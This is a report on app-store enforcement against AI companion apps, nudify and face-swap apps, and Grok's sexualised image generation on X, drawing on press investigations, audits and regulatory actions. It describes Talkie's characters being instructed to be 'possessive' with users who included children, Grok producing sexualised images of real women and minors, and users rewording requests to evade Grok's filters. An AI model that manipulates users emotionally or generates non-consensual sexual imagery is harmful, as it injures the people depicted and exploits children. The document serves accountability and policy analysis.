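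Using estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic, the Tech Transparency Project reported that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The $3.9 billion is what the apps took in worldwide, though some commentary has presented it as Apple's and Google's income. Even at the maximum commission of 30%, the stores' share would be about $1.2 billion. The downloads average about 41 million per app, which suggests that the list includes some very popular general photo and video editors. Most of those editors' revenue may be unrelated to undressing people in images.

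By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six, according to EconoTimes. Google said it had suspended the apps that broke its rules and had restricted related search terms. The removed apps kept working on the test phones.

### Talkie

The companion app Talkie had an adult rating on the iPhone, but children used it anyway. MiniMax, the Shanghai AI company that owns Talkie, launched it in 2023. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) cites an estimate of 11 million monthly users across the app and its website in October 2026. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

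The app's age rating differed between stores and perhaps between countries. Deepsee recorded a Teen rating on Google Play in July 2026. In late November, Reuters' *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) said the app was rated 18+ in both stores. But Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, reported on 28 November that the American listing on Google Play was still rated Teen. The two reports could both be right if Google Play's rating varied by country.

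Talkie was rated 18+ on the App Store, but its own rules allowed younger users. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the minimum age was 14 or 16, depending on the country, and users could state their own age. Where the minimum was 14, a 15-year-old could sign up without giving a false age.

Many children used Talkie. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) cites a survey by Australia's eSafety Commissioner that estimated the app had around 50,000 Australian users aged 10 to 17. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom found that about 3% of children aged 8 to 14 had visited Talkie in a single month, according to 雷科技.

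Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, investigated the app Talkie together. Parents in Australia and the United States told them about sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children and the app's characters. One American mother learned that her daughters, aged 10 and 13, had been using it on a second phone she did not know about, so parental controls on a child's own phone would not have helped. She also learned that the older girl had sexual role-play conversations every day.

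The reporters also obtained company documents. According to Faisal, these said that MiniMax aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users, and told engineers to penalise chatbots in testing if they could not keep a conversation going. MiniMax's published code instructed characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". Users of Talkie and Xingye averaged more than 70 minutes a day in the apps. MiniMax did not answer the ABC's requests for comment. The documents suggest that the children's attachment to the characters was not an accident, but they do not establish that MiniMax was targeting children.

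Apple removed Talkie worldwide after the reporters asked it for comment, and gave sexual content as the reason. Sources disagree about the day. Faisal cites tracking by the site CompanionHunt, which found that between 17 and 18 November the app disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that carried it. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store* (2026) puts the removal on Wednesday 25 November, the day the investigation came out. Apple may have removed the app on the earlier date and confirmed it publicly a week later.

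Talkie was still on Google Play on 24 November, with more than 50 million downloads there, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Kowalski's article describes the listing on 28 November. Talkie's website also stayed open.

Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, reported that Talkie had disappeared from the American store before, for unspecified "technical reasons", and that Google Play had kept the app that time too. Faisal writes that Apple removed Talkie in 2024 over objectionable user-generated content, and that MiniMax released a new version in 2025. If these are the same event, the public explanation at the time left out the objectionable content, which parents would have wanted to know about.

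Apple's ban on pornography covers apps for adults as well as children, so Apple could remove Talkie for sexual content without deciding whether the app had done enough to keep children out. The removal also took the app away from adults. Faisal calls Talkie the biggest name in a run of companion apps that have left the App Store since mid-October, when Apple tightened its guidelines. Apple may therefore be enforcing its content rules more strictly because the age rating was not keeping children away.

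### Should the stores check ages?

Some lawmakers want the stores to determine customers' ages and pass the result to apps. Texas has such a law, SB 2420, which a court injunction blocked for a time. According to PPC Land, Apple started applying the law's age assurance requirements to new Apple accounts in Texas on 4 June 2026, after the injunction ended. The end of the injunction does not necessarily settle whether the law is constitutional. Utah, Louisiana and California have passed related laws, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones.

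Age assurance means any way of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport. Apple's system in Texas combines it with parental consent for minors and the Declared Age Range API, which lets an app request the user's age range. The app can then block children from some features or from the whole app.

Supporters of age checks by app stores can point to how poorly apps check age themselves. Deepsee tested Character.AI's age gate on a new Android phone. An account with an under-18 birth date could browse public chats and create characters but could not hold open-ended conversations. The testers then registered a second account on the same phone with an adult's birth date and had the full app within minutes. An age supplied by the store would have stayed the same for every account they registered. With ages from the store, Talkie would also have known which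 of its users were 15. One check at the store is less trouble for families than a check in every app, and Apple and Google are probably better than a small developer at keeping a copy of a passport safe.

Age checks would not have changed the result of the Tech Transparency Project's test, however. Apple and Google already had the boy's age as 13, and they applied it on the controlled accounts. The stores allowed the apps because the apps' ratings were suitable for a 13-year-old. The 1,058 companion apps rated 4+ would likewise remain open to a child whose age the store had correctly verified. A legislature that wants to prevent this also has to make someone responsible for the accuracy of ratings.

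The privacy objection is that a store cannot identify children without checking adults too. If it relies on declared birth dates, children can lie to the store as easily as they now lie to an app. If it asks for documents or estimates age from a face, everyone who wants an app has to hand over sensitive information, even if they only want a calculator or a train timetable. Sharing an age range instead of a birth date limits what each app learns, but it still tells every developer who asks which users are children. Most developers would use that information to protect children, but a few might misuse it.

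The free-speech objection to age checks in app stores is that they cover too wide a range of material. A law that requires an age check for a pornographic website affects one kind of material, but an app store also distributes newspapers, religious texts, messaging services and books. A rule for the whole store requires an age check or a parent's permission for all of them. Where permission is required, parents could stop a 16-year-old from downloading an app about a subject they disapprove of. The objection is weaker if the law covers only certain kinds of app, such as companion apps, but then somebody has to decide which apps those are, and the age ratings are a poor guide.

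Large app makers also stand to gain from these laws. If Apple and Google must check ages, a social network or chatbot company avoids much of the cost and can blame the store when a child gets through. The store has little control over what an app does after it is downloaded. Apple could verify every user's age in Texas and still have no say in whether MiniMax tells its characters to be possessive. But a company that receives a reliable signal that a user is 13 can hardly claim it thought the user was an adult. How far the laws shift responsibility therefore depends on what they require of an app after it receives the signal.

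Some governments put the duty directly on app makers. China already forbids AI services from simulating intimate relationships with minors, according to Faisal, and Australia's government is preparing a law that would fine companion app makers up to A$100 million for failing to prevent harm from emotional dependence. Such a duty would cover Talkie's website and Android app as well as its iPhone app.

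## How well do the stores catch apps that undress people in photos?

Apple and Google ban nudify apps for adults as well as children, yet outsiders keep finding dozens of them through the stores' own search. These apps are a clearer test of enforcement than companion apps, because a correct age rating would not make them acceptable. The stores enforce the ban badly, but it is hard to say how badly, because nobody outside the two companies knows how many nudify apps they reject, and some of the apps that outsiders count are ordinary photo editors that lack a filter to block nude images.

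### The January and April tests

The Tech Transparency Project published the first large test of 2026 in January, in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. The group took candidate apps from the top search results in each store and a list supplied by the American broadcaster CNBC. It uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women who do not exist and asked each app to undress them. For face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another's body, it supplied a nude picture as the second image. It used only free features and judged apps that had none by the templates on their home screens.

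They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. AppMagic estimated that the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned the developers of others, though the Tech Transparency Project counted 27 removals. Google removed 31, so each company took down a little under 60% of the apps on its list. Some developers fixed their apps instead. The Polish maker of a dress-up app admitted that the app "should not behave in this way" and released a new Android version the same day, but said the iPhone version would take longer.

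In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined what the stores show people who search for such apps. Researchers set up new accounts with no history, entered seven search terms in each store and tested the first ten results for each term, including advertisements. Many apps appeared more than once, leaving 46 different apps from the App Store and 49 from Google Play. Of these, 18 of Apple's and 20 of Google's, or about 40% of each group, could undress a woman or put her in scanty clothing. The investigation found 31 such apps with age ratings that allowed minors.

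The stores were also promoting some of these apps, which is harder to excuse than failing to notice them. In three of the seven App Store searches, the first result was an advertisement for an app that failed the test, and Apple controls all the advertising in its store. On Google Play, two searches brought up a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. One of these offered templates for undressing the person in an uploaded photo and for showing that person in forced sex, so Google would not have needed to test it for a hidden use. Apple's automatic search suggestions led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

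Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven after the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News shared the findings. The January report had also led to changes in three apps that produced nudity in the first test. They blocked it in the second, although they would still put the woman in a bikini.

### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers used search terms that nudify apps were likely to match, so the 40% failure rate applies to little beyond those search results. It does not mean that 40% of all photo apps can undress people.

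The tests also cannot measure what share of nudify apps the stores catch. The Tech Transparency Project found about 50 on the App Store in January. If those were the only ones that got through out of 5,000 submitted in a year, Apple stopped about 99%. If developers submitted only 100, Apple stopped about half.

Apple's totals don't show how well it catches nudify apps. Apple says it kept 150,000 apps with safety issues from customers in a year, about 3,000 times as many as the 47 apps the group found in January, but nobody outside Apple knows how many of the 150,000 were nudify apps. A store also has little excuse for missing an app that appears on the first page of an obvious search, however many others it rejects.

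The download figures are the weakest part of the evidence because they include people who use the apps lawfully. In the January test, an app with a template for removing a woman's clothes had a little over 10,000 downloads, according to AppMagic, while a general AI video app had more than 10 million. A few popular editors therefore account for most of the total, and most of their users were probably doing something harmless. The total rose from 483 million downloads in the April test to 5.5 billion in the Tech Transparency Project's October report, but the October search was wider, so the increase does not show that abuse rose elevenfold.

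The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores' share of the revenue may explain their lack of vigilance. At the maximum commission of 30%, the January apps would have earned Apple and Google a total of about $35 million over the apps' lifetime, from both lawful and abusive uses. That is very little for companies of this size, and hardly worth risking a scandal. I would look first at the cost of testing so many apps as an explanation.

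 The testing itself takes time, payment and staff who are willing to do unpleasant work.

Some developers dispute that their apps broke any rule. The maker of a companion app that blocked a request to show a woman topless but put her in a bikini told the Tech Transparency Project that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". Google's policy is broader than that reply suggests, since it covers sexually suggestive poses by minimally clothed people and apps that degrade or objectify someone. But Google seems to read its policy less strictly than the group does. A lawyer for another app, which offered bikini templates, said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant.

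The harm is difficult to detect because it depends on consent, which the app cannot verify. A customer using an app to try on swimwear and a pupil using it to humiliate a classmate may upload the same kind of photo.

### Ordinary apps without a filter

An academic audit avoids some of these problems because it searched for face-swap apps, which mostly promise funny pictures of friends and celebrities, rather than nudify apps. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) collected 420 listings from the two stores. Of these, 155 worked and let the user supply both pictures. The researchers tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that covered women and men with light and dark skin.

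In 109 of the 155 apps (70%), all four attempts succeeded. Another 16 refused some of the pictures, and 30 refused all of them. Eight of the 16 failed only on a person with dark skin, a bias that other researchers have found in deepfake detectors. Even if every app the team could not test was harmless, about a quarter of the 420 listings had no working safeguard.

These face-swap apps make fake nudes by joining a real person's face to a nude picture the user supplies, rather than by undressing the person in a photo. A nudity filter would have stopped this. Some apps warned users against explicit uploads and then made the picture anyway.

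Of the audited apps, 80% of those on the App Store failed completely, compared with 59% on Google Play, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the stores' rules may explain the gap, because Google required AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple had no specific policy for them. Apple's guideline 1.2 has expressly covered AI content creation apps since October, so repeating the audit would give some idea of whether the wording of a rule matters.

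None of the 155 apps advertised that it could make nude images. The researchers also found that an app's popularity, store description, terms of service and privacy policy did not predict whether it would fail, so a store has to test the app itself.

Sixty-one of the 109 apps without safeguards charged users before letting them swap faces. The Tech Transparency Project tested only free features, which may make its counts too low, even if its broad definition pushes them up.

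### Why review misses these apps

A face-swap app looks harmless when a reviewer opens it, and it does what its listing describes. The reviewer has to try to make a nude image, possibly after paying, to discover that the app has no nudity filter. Some filters work only part of the time, so the reviewer also has to try other pictures. Each version needs its own test too, since in January one app undressed a woman on Android while its iPhone version blocked the same request. Apple's 2021 figures suggest that reviewers had about 12 minutes per submission, so few could have done all this.

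The law may also discourage such testing. Daffalla and colleagues worry about the legal risk to store staff who use AI-generated nude images to test apps, and ask lawmakers to protect staff who do so in good faith.

Developers do not always know what their apps can do, especially if they rely on another company's model. In April, a wrapper app that used xAI's image model produced a topless picture, although xAI's own Grok app refused similar requests. The wrapper's developer told the Tech Transparency Project that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. The app had been marketed as unfiltered, which makes that claim less convincing, but the quick fix shows that adding a safeguard can take little effort. Of the face-swap apps that disclosed in their privacy policies where they process faces, most used a server, where a developer can add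 a filter for every user at once.

Other developers deliberately hide the feature. In August 2026 Apple removed an "AI image styler" that made pornographic deepfakes of real people. The technology magazine Wired had found ads for it on platforms run by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (Mendes, 2026, *Apple pulls AI 'nudify' app promoted in Meta ads*). One ad showed a woman who closely resembled a prominent American politician. Apple said the app had added the prohibited features after review.

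At the start of November, Wired described a much larger operation, a network of more than 400 apps and websites (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). The apps were disguised as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. After installation, they contacted a server that controlled whether the user saw the harmless interface or a deepfake generator.

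Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). The 400 include websites and Google Play apps, so subtracting 19 from 400 doesn't show how many apps Apple left in place. Google also removed some apps, but Gangwar gives no number.

Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later changed the website from which the apps loaded their content. This may well be accurate, but Apple is in effect admitting that its approval covers only what the developer chooses to show during review. If a server decides what each user sees, a second review could fail in the same way.

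The operators openly promoted the apps on Meta's platforms with explicit deepfakes, as the developer of the "image styler" had done in August. Apple and Google could look for advertisements that lead to their stores and compare the advertised features with those in the store listing. That would probably catch more disguised apps than a longer review before publication.

Removal also does little to stop a developer who can publish another app under another name. An operator with hundreds of apps can stay in business after losing 19 of them. Even a developer whom Apple expels may be able to return through a new company. Wired traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, which reportedly removed signs of its connection to the apps when reporters contacted it.

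It can be hard to find out who is behind an app even without such a network. In the April test, the Tech Transparency Project's emails to some developers bounced, and one Google Play developer went by only a first name. Google's new identity checks should make it harder for offenders to return, though a determined operator can register a new company and pass them. US senators raised the problems of repeat offenders and checks after approval in letters dated 18 November 2026.

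Tougher treatment of repeat offenders could also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of app review, argues in a later post that Tsai quotes that the staff who now expel developers also have to deal with a developer's tenth resubmission. If he is right, Apple may mistake persistence for dishonesty. Evidence that several accounts share servers or bank details would be a better reason to expel someone than a long record of rejected updates.

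### Who finds the apps?

In the best-known cases of 2026, Apple and Google acted after someone else had found the apps or threatened legal action. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that the July removals came after legal action against Apple, in the same week as a demand from San Francisco.

| Month in 2026 | Who raised the problem | What the stores removed |
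|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | Apple 28 apps, Google 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| July | Legal action against Apple | Apple several |
| August | Wired | Apple 1 |
| November | Wired | Apple 19, Google an unknown number |

The table cannot show how often the stores find such apps themselves, because Apple and Google seldom announce it. Of the 420 listings that Daffalla and colleagues collected, 43 disappeared before the team could test them. Apple or Google may have removed some of those, or the developers may have withdrawn them for unrelated reasons. Of the apps in the October test, Apple had removed 25 by 28 September, about two weeks before the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Apple probably found those 25 without help, unless the group or a reporter had alerted it earlier.

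The April test is still strong evidence that Apple and Google were not looking hard enough. By then, they had known for weeks which apps the January researchers had found and what kind of search led to them. A few employees could have repeated those searches and tested the first page of results within days. If they had done so regularly, the Tech Transparency Project should not have found so many apps the same way. Google's spokesman said in April that the company investigates "when violations of our policies are reported to us", which suggests that it was relying heavily on complaints. By August, Google said it was repeatedly testing apps after they were published, but the October researchers still found dozens of apps on Google Play.

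Relying on outsiders leaves large gaps. The Tech Transparency Project searched in English and did not pay for subscriptions, so it was unlikely to find an app that advertises only in Turkish or charges from the first screen. Journalists move on to other subjects, and they cannot see the customer complaints, refund requests and payment records that might help a store connect one abusive app to the next. An app that goes undetected keeps gaining users, most of whom will still have it after the store removes it.

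Daffalla and colleagues recommend that the stores regularly sample AI image apps and try to misuse them. Such tests would miss apps that show testers a harmless version, but they would find the many apps whose developers never added a filter. If Apple and Google chose the sample at random and published the share that failed, outsiders could also see whether enforcement was improving from year to year.

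## What did Apple and Google do about Grok and X?

Neither company removed Grok or X from its store in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines, demanded changes and privately threatened to remove Grok, then approved a revised version. Google's response is not publicly known.

Apple and Google could easily find the problem with Grok, because it posted its pictures in public and xAI advertised a "spicy" mode. The developers of disguised nudify apps, by contrast, hide the feature from reviewers. The episode therefore shows how Apple and Google treat a large company's app once they know it breaks their rules.

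### What Grok produced

Grok was available through a public account on X, a separate app and a website. On X, a user could reply to somebody's photo with a request to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation, where the person in the photo and everyone else could see it. The Grok app and website made pictures in private. Apple and Google distribute the X and Grok apps but have no control over the website.

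xAI released Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) covers. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported. In the nine days from that date, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

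In the New York Times, Conger and colleagues estimated how many of these were sexual by running two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified pictures of women and the other classified pictures as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection of the results. Their deliberately conservative estimate was that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women, an average of about 8,300 an hour. An analysis that *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites found a similar rate, up to 6,700 an hour, over one day in late December.

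The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. By that definition, 12,995 of the images (65%) were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images from those days would be sexualised.

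The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Some later accounts describe all of these images as child sexual abuse material, but the sample doesn't support that, because the group's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear.

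The earliest large sample came from *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms. It covered 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but the group used a Google AI model to judge age, and that figure includes children in ordinary clothes.

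These figures don't count victims, because the researchers could see what a person in a picture was wearing but not whether that person was real or had consented. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that users were mostly altering photos of others. The estimates also leave out anything people made privately on the Grok app and website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

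xAI had few people to prevent any of this. Its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### The calls for removal

On 9 January, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple and Google, asking them to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued that the stores' rules already banned such images, and contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement. Wyden's office summarised the letter in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*.

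The senators also argued that leaving Grok alone would undermine Apple's and Google's claim, made "in public and in court", that their app stores are safer than direct downloads. This was a shrewd point to put to Apple, which uses the safety of its review process to justify its control over what people can install on an iPhone. That justification would be harder to believe if Apple let an app break its rules in front of millions of people.

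Five days later, 28 organisations, including UltraViolet, asked Apple in an open letter to remove both apps (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations*, 2026). The coalition also sent Google a letter (Satter, *Women’s, advocacy groups call on Apple, Google to drop X and Grok*, Reuters, 2026).

Both stores had grounds to act. Apple had not yet extended guideline 1.2 to AI content creation apps, but the guideline already covered the pictures posted on X. Apple's general ban on offensive material applied to both X and the Grok app. Google's policy already required AI apps to block prohibited content.

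### Apple's private threat

Apple did not comment publicly in January. It answered the senators in a letter dated 30 January, which NBC News obtained and published in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes what Apple said it had done.

Apple concluded that both X and Grok violated its guidelines, contacted the teams behind them and demanded a plan for moderating content. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". Both teams then submitted revised versions. Apple decided that X had substantially resolved its violations but Grok had not, so it rejected the Grok submission and warned that, without further changes, "the app could be removed from the App Store". After more exchanges, Apple found that a later version of Grok had substantially improved and approved it.

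xAI promised measures including limits on image editing and stronger access controls, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. The moderation plan is not public, and it is unclear how Apple tested the revised apps.

The letter is Apple's own account, written to lawmakers who had accused it of failing to act, so Apple had a reason to sound firm. The basic sequence is still credible, because X did not deny Apple's threat in its response to NBC's report, a list of safeguards reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*.

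Apple's distinction between the two apps also matches what outsiders found. In the last week of December, about half the images that AI Forensics collected from Grok on X showed people in minimal clothing. The share was below 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok on X ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to the Grok app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

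Neither The Next Web nor MacRumors gives the date when Apple approved the final version of Grok, so it is unclear how strict Apple was in the end. Apple must have approved it by 30 January, because it mentioned the approval in its letter. If Apple approved it after 22 January, xAI probably tightened the app in little more than a week. If Apple approved it earlier, it accepted a version that still made sexual images.

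Grok could still make pictures after Apple rejected an update, because the existing versions stayed in the store and kept working. The rejections put pressure on xAI mainly because Apple could remove the app next, a serious threat to a company trying to attract users.

Far less is known about Google's response. The senators and the advocacy groups wrote to both companies, and Grok and X stayed on Google Play, but no letter like Apple's has become public. Google may have made similar demands in private, or it may have done nothing. It could also have left the matter to Apple, because any change xAI made on its servers to satisfy Apple would also have reached Android users.

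### Pressure from governments

Apple was one of many organisations pressing xAI that month. Most of the dates in this timeline come from AI Forensics and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation into Grok deepfakes on X |
| 5 January | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain how it is protecting users |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of the year |
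| 8 or 9 January | X restricts Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 9 January | The three senators write to Apple and Google |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia have blocked Grok by this date |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; the 28 organisations write to Apple |
| 14 or 15 January | X says Grok on X will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes |
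| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 30 January | Apple describes its own action in a letter to the senators |

Journalists and lawyers give different explanations for the changes. MacRumors calls Apple the "instigator", and The Next Web says the letter explains xAI's restrictions. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* attributes X's response to mounting pressure from regulators. The Associated Press presents the limit to paying users as a response to the bans in Asia and other countries' investigations.

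The timing rules out part of the Associated Press's explanation. X limited the tools to paying users on 8 or 9 January, before Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The blocks therefore did not cause the limit, although X may have expected them. The date fits better with Ofcom's deadline of 9 January. The limit may also have followed a message from Apple, but nobody outside the two companies knows when Apple first contacted xAI.

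In mid-January, X and xAI also promised to stop users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where such pictures are illegal, according to Futurism. This restriction looks like a response to governments, because Apple's content rules on such pictures do not vary by country. X's worldwide ban on editing photos of real people could have been a response to Apple, regulators, advertisers or all of them.

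The effect of Apple's threat cannot be separated from that of the other demands, because they all reached the same company within a few weeks and asked for much the same thing. Comparing iPhones with Android phones would not isolate the effect either, because xAI could change the image generator for both at once.

Any effect Apple had of its own was probably on the Grok app, where some regulators had little power. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with each other or find through search, and an image that a chatbot makes for one person is usually neither. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own apps and website.

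Apple's guidelines let it hold the Grok app to the same standard as X, and Apple said it kept pressing xAI over Grok after it was satisfied with X. But California was also investigating xAI, and two countries had blocked Grok, so xAI had other reasons to fix the app.

### Did the changes last?

xAI's restrictions greatly reduced the number of new images on X, but X was slow to remove old ones. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine.

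In April, NBC News found far fewer sexualised deepfakes from Grok on X than in January. Grok could still make them, and some users had reworded their requests to get past the safeguards. In the same month, however, the Grok app refused the Tech Transparency Project's requests to undress a woman.

These results are compatible. The group's test shows that the app's filter blocked some requests, and NBC's shows that people who kept trying could get round it. Apple may well have been right to call Grok substantially improved, but a filter that stops most users can still fail to protect a woman from a persistent harasser.

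Later in the year, Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, and the images disappeared shortly afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. This suggests that xAI was still leaving journalists to find its failures, but it does not show that xAI broke a promise to Apple, because Apple's review does not cover the website. Apple has not said whether it tested the Grok app again after approving it.

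### The investigations and lawsuits

After almost a year, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has reached a decision. Ofcom narrowed its case in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that accounts that had not completed an age check could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom now plans to focus on whether the company protected people from illegal content. Ofcom has not issued the provisional findings that must come before a penalty. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

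The European case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU can enforce the Digital Services Act at all. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. X has filed three of these assessments, and none covered Grok, although it was part of the network. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should make clear that platforms cannot leave out built-in services. She also notes that American officials are pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly.

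An EU ban on AI nudification tools began to apply at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have not yet vigorously enforced the existing ones, and the Commission's slow progress supports her view. But the Digital Services Act did not cover the Grok app and website, so enforcing it better would not have dealt with the images people made there.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used people's personal data lawfully and had adequate safeguards against harmful images.

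Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November. The defendants include X Corp and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while knowingly leaving out obvious safeguards.

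Virginia's complaint cites xAI's instructions to the model, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean that someone is a minor. Virginia also alleges that X misled the public in January about its new limits, because people could still make the images on the Grok app and website. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations and the companies' unlawful gains. Oregon also wants the companies to give up their profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized*).

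These are allegations by two Democratic attorneys general, and OPB notes that both suits rely heavily on press investigations. A trial may reveal more about what happened in January than Apple has, because the companies' internal records could show when xAI tightened the Grok app's restrictions and whether it did so to satisfy Apple.

### Good judgement or special treatment?

Apple's defenders can say that its threat to remove the apps got results without cutting new users off from the rest of X over one feature. Removal would have left the image generator running for everyone who already had the apps, whereas the threat gave xAI a reason to restrict it for all users. Apple would also have had less leverage over xAI after removing the apps.

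Keeping the negotiations private may also have helped them. Musk can reach millions of people through his own social network, and a public ultimatum might have turned a dispute about safeguards into one about censorship. Apple normally keeps its correspondence with developers private, so its silence in January was not in itself a favour to Musk.

Critics say Apple spared a powerful owner a penalty that its rules called for. Apple had found that both the X and Grok apps broke its guidelines, but it still let people download them while it considered successive submissions. By contrast, it had given Parler only 24 hours to respond before deciding to remove the app. heise online reports that critics believe Apple would have been stricter with a small developer.

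It is less clear than the critics suggest that the rules called for removal. Apple's guidelines allow removal but leave the decision to Apple, and most developers whose apps fail review get a chance to fix them. By June, Apple's published procedure allowed immediate removal for "egregious" violations. Sexualised images of children, made in public and in large numbers, would surely qualify, but the public record does not show that this procedure applied in January.

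The stores' commissions give critics another reason for suspicion. When X restricted the image tools to paying users, it gave people a reason to subscribe, and new subscriptions could bring the stores more commission. Paying users' share of the images rose from 22% to almost 100%, according to AI Forensics. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". There is no evidence that commissions influenced either store, and Apple later demanded more than restricting the tools to paying users.

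The case for patience is much stronger for X than for the Grok app. X improved quickly, and most of what people do on it does not involve making images. The Grok app was slower to comply, and its users would have lost less from a temporary removal because they could have opened the same chatbot in a browser. Apple could also have insisted that xAI switch off image editing for photos of people until the app passed review, which would have left the rest of the chatbot available. Apple may have asked for this, but the published accounts of its letter do not mention it.

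Even if Apple was right to negotiate in private, it had little reason to keep the outcome secret. By 30 January it had approved the new version of Grok, so publicity could no longer spoil the negotiations. If Apple had announced the outcome, parents would have learned that the app had broken its rules on sexual content, other developers would have seen what Apple expects from an image generator, and researchers would have had specific promises to test. The public learned of the threat more than two months later, and only because senators had asked Apple to explain itself and NBC obtained the reply.

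## Are large companies treated more leniently than small ones?

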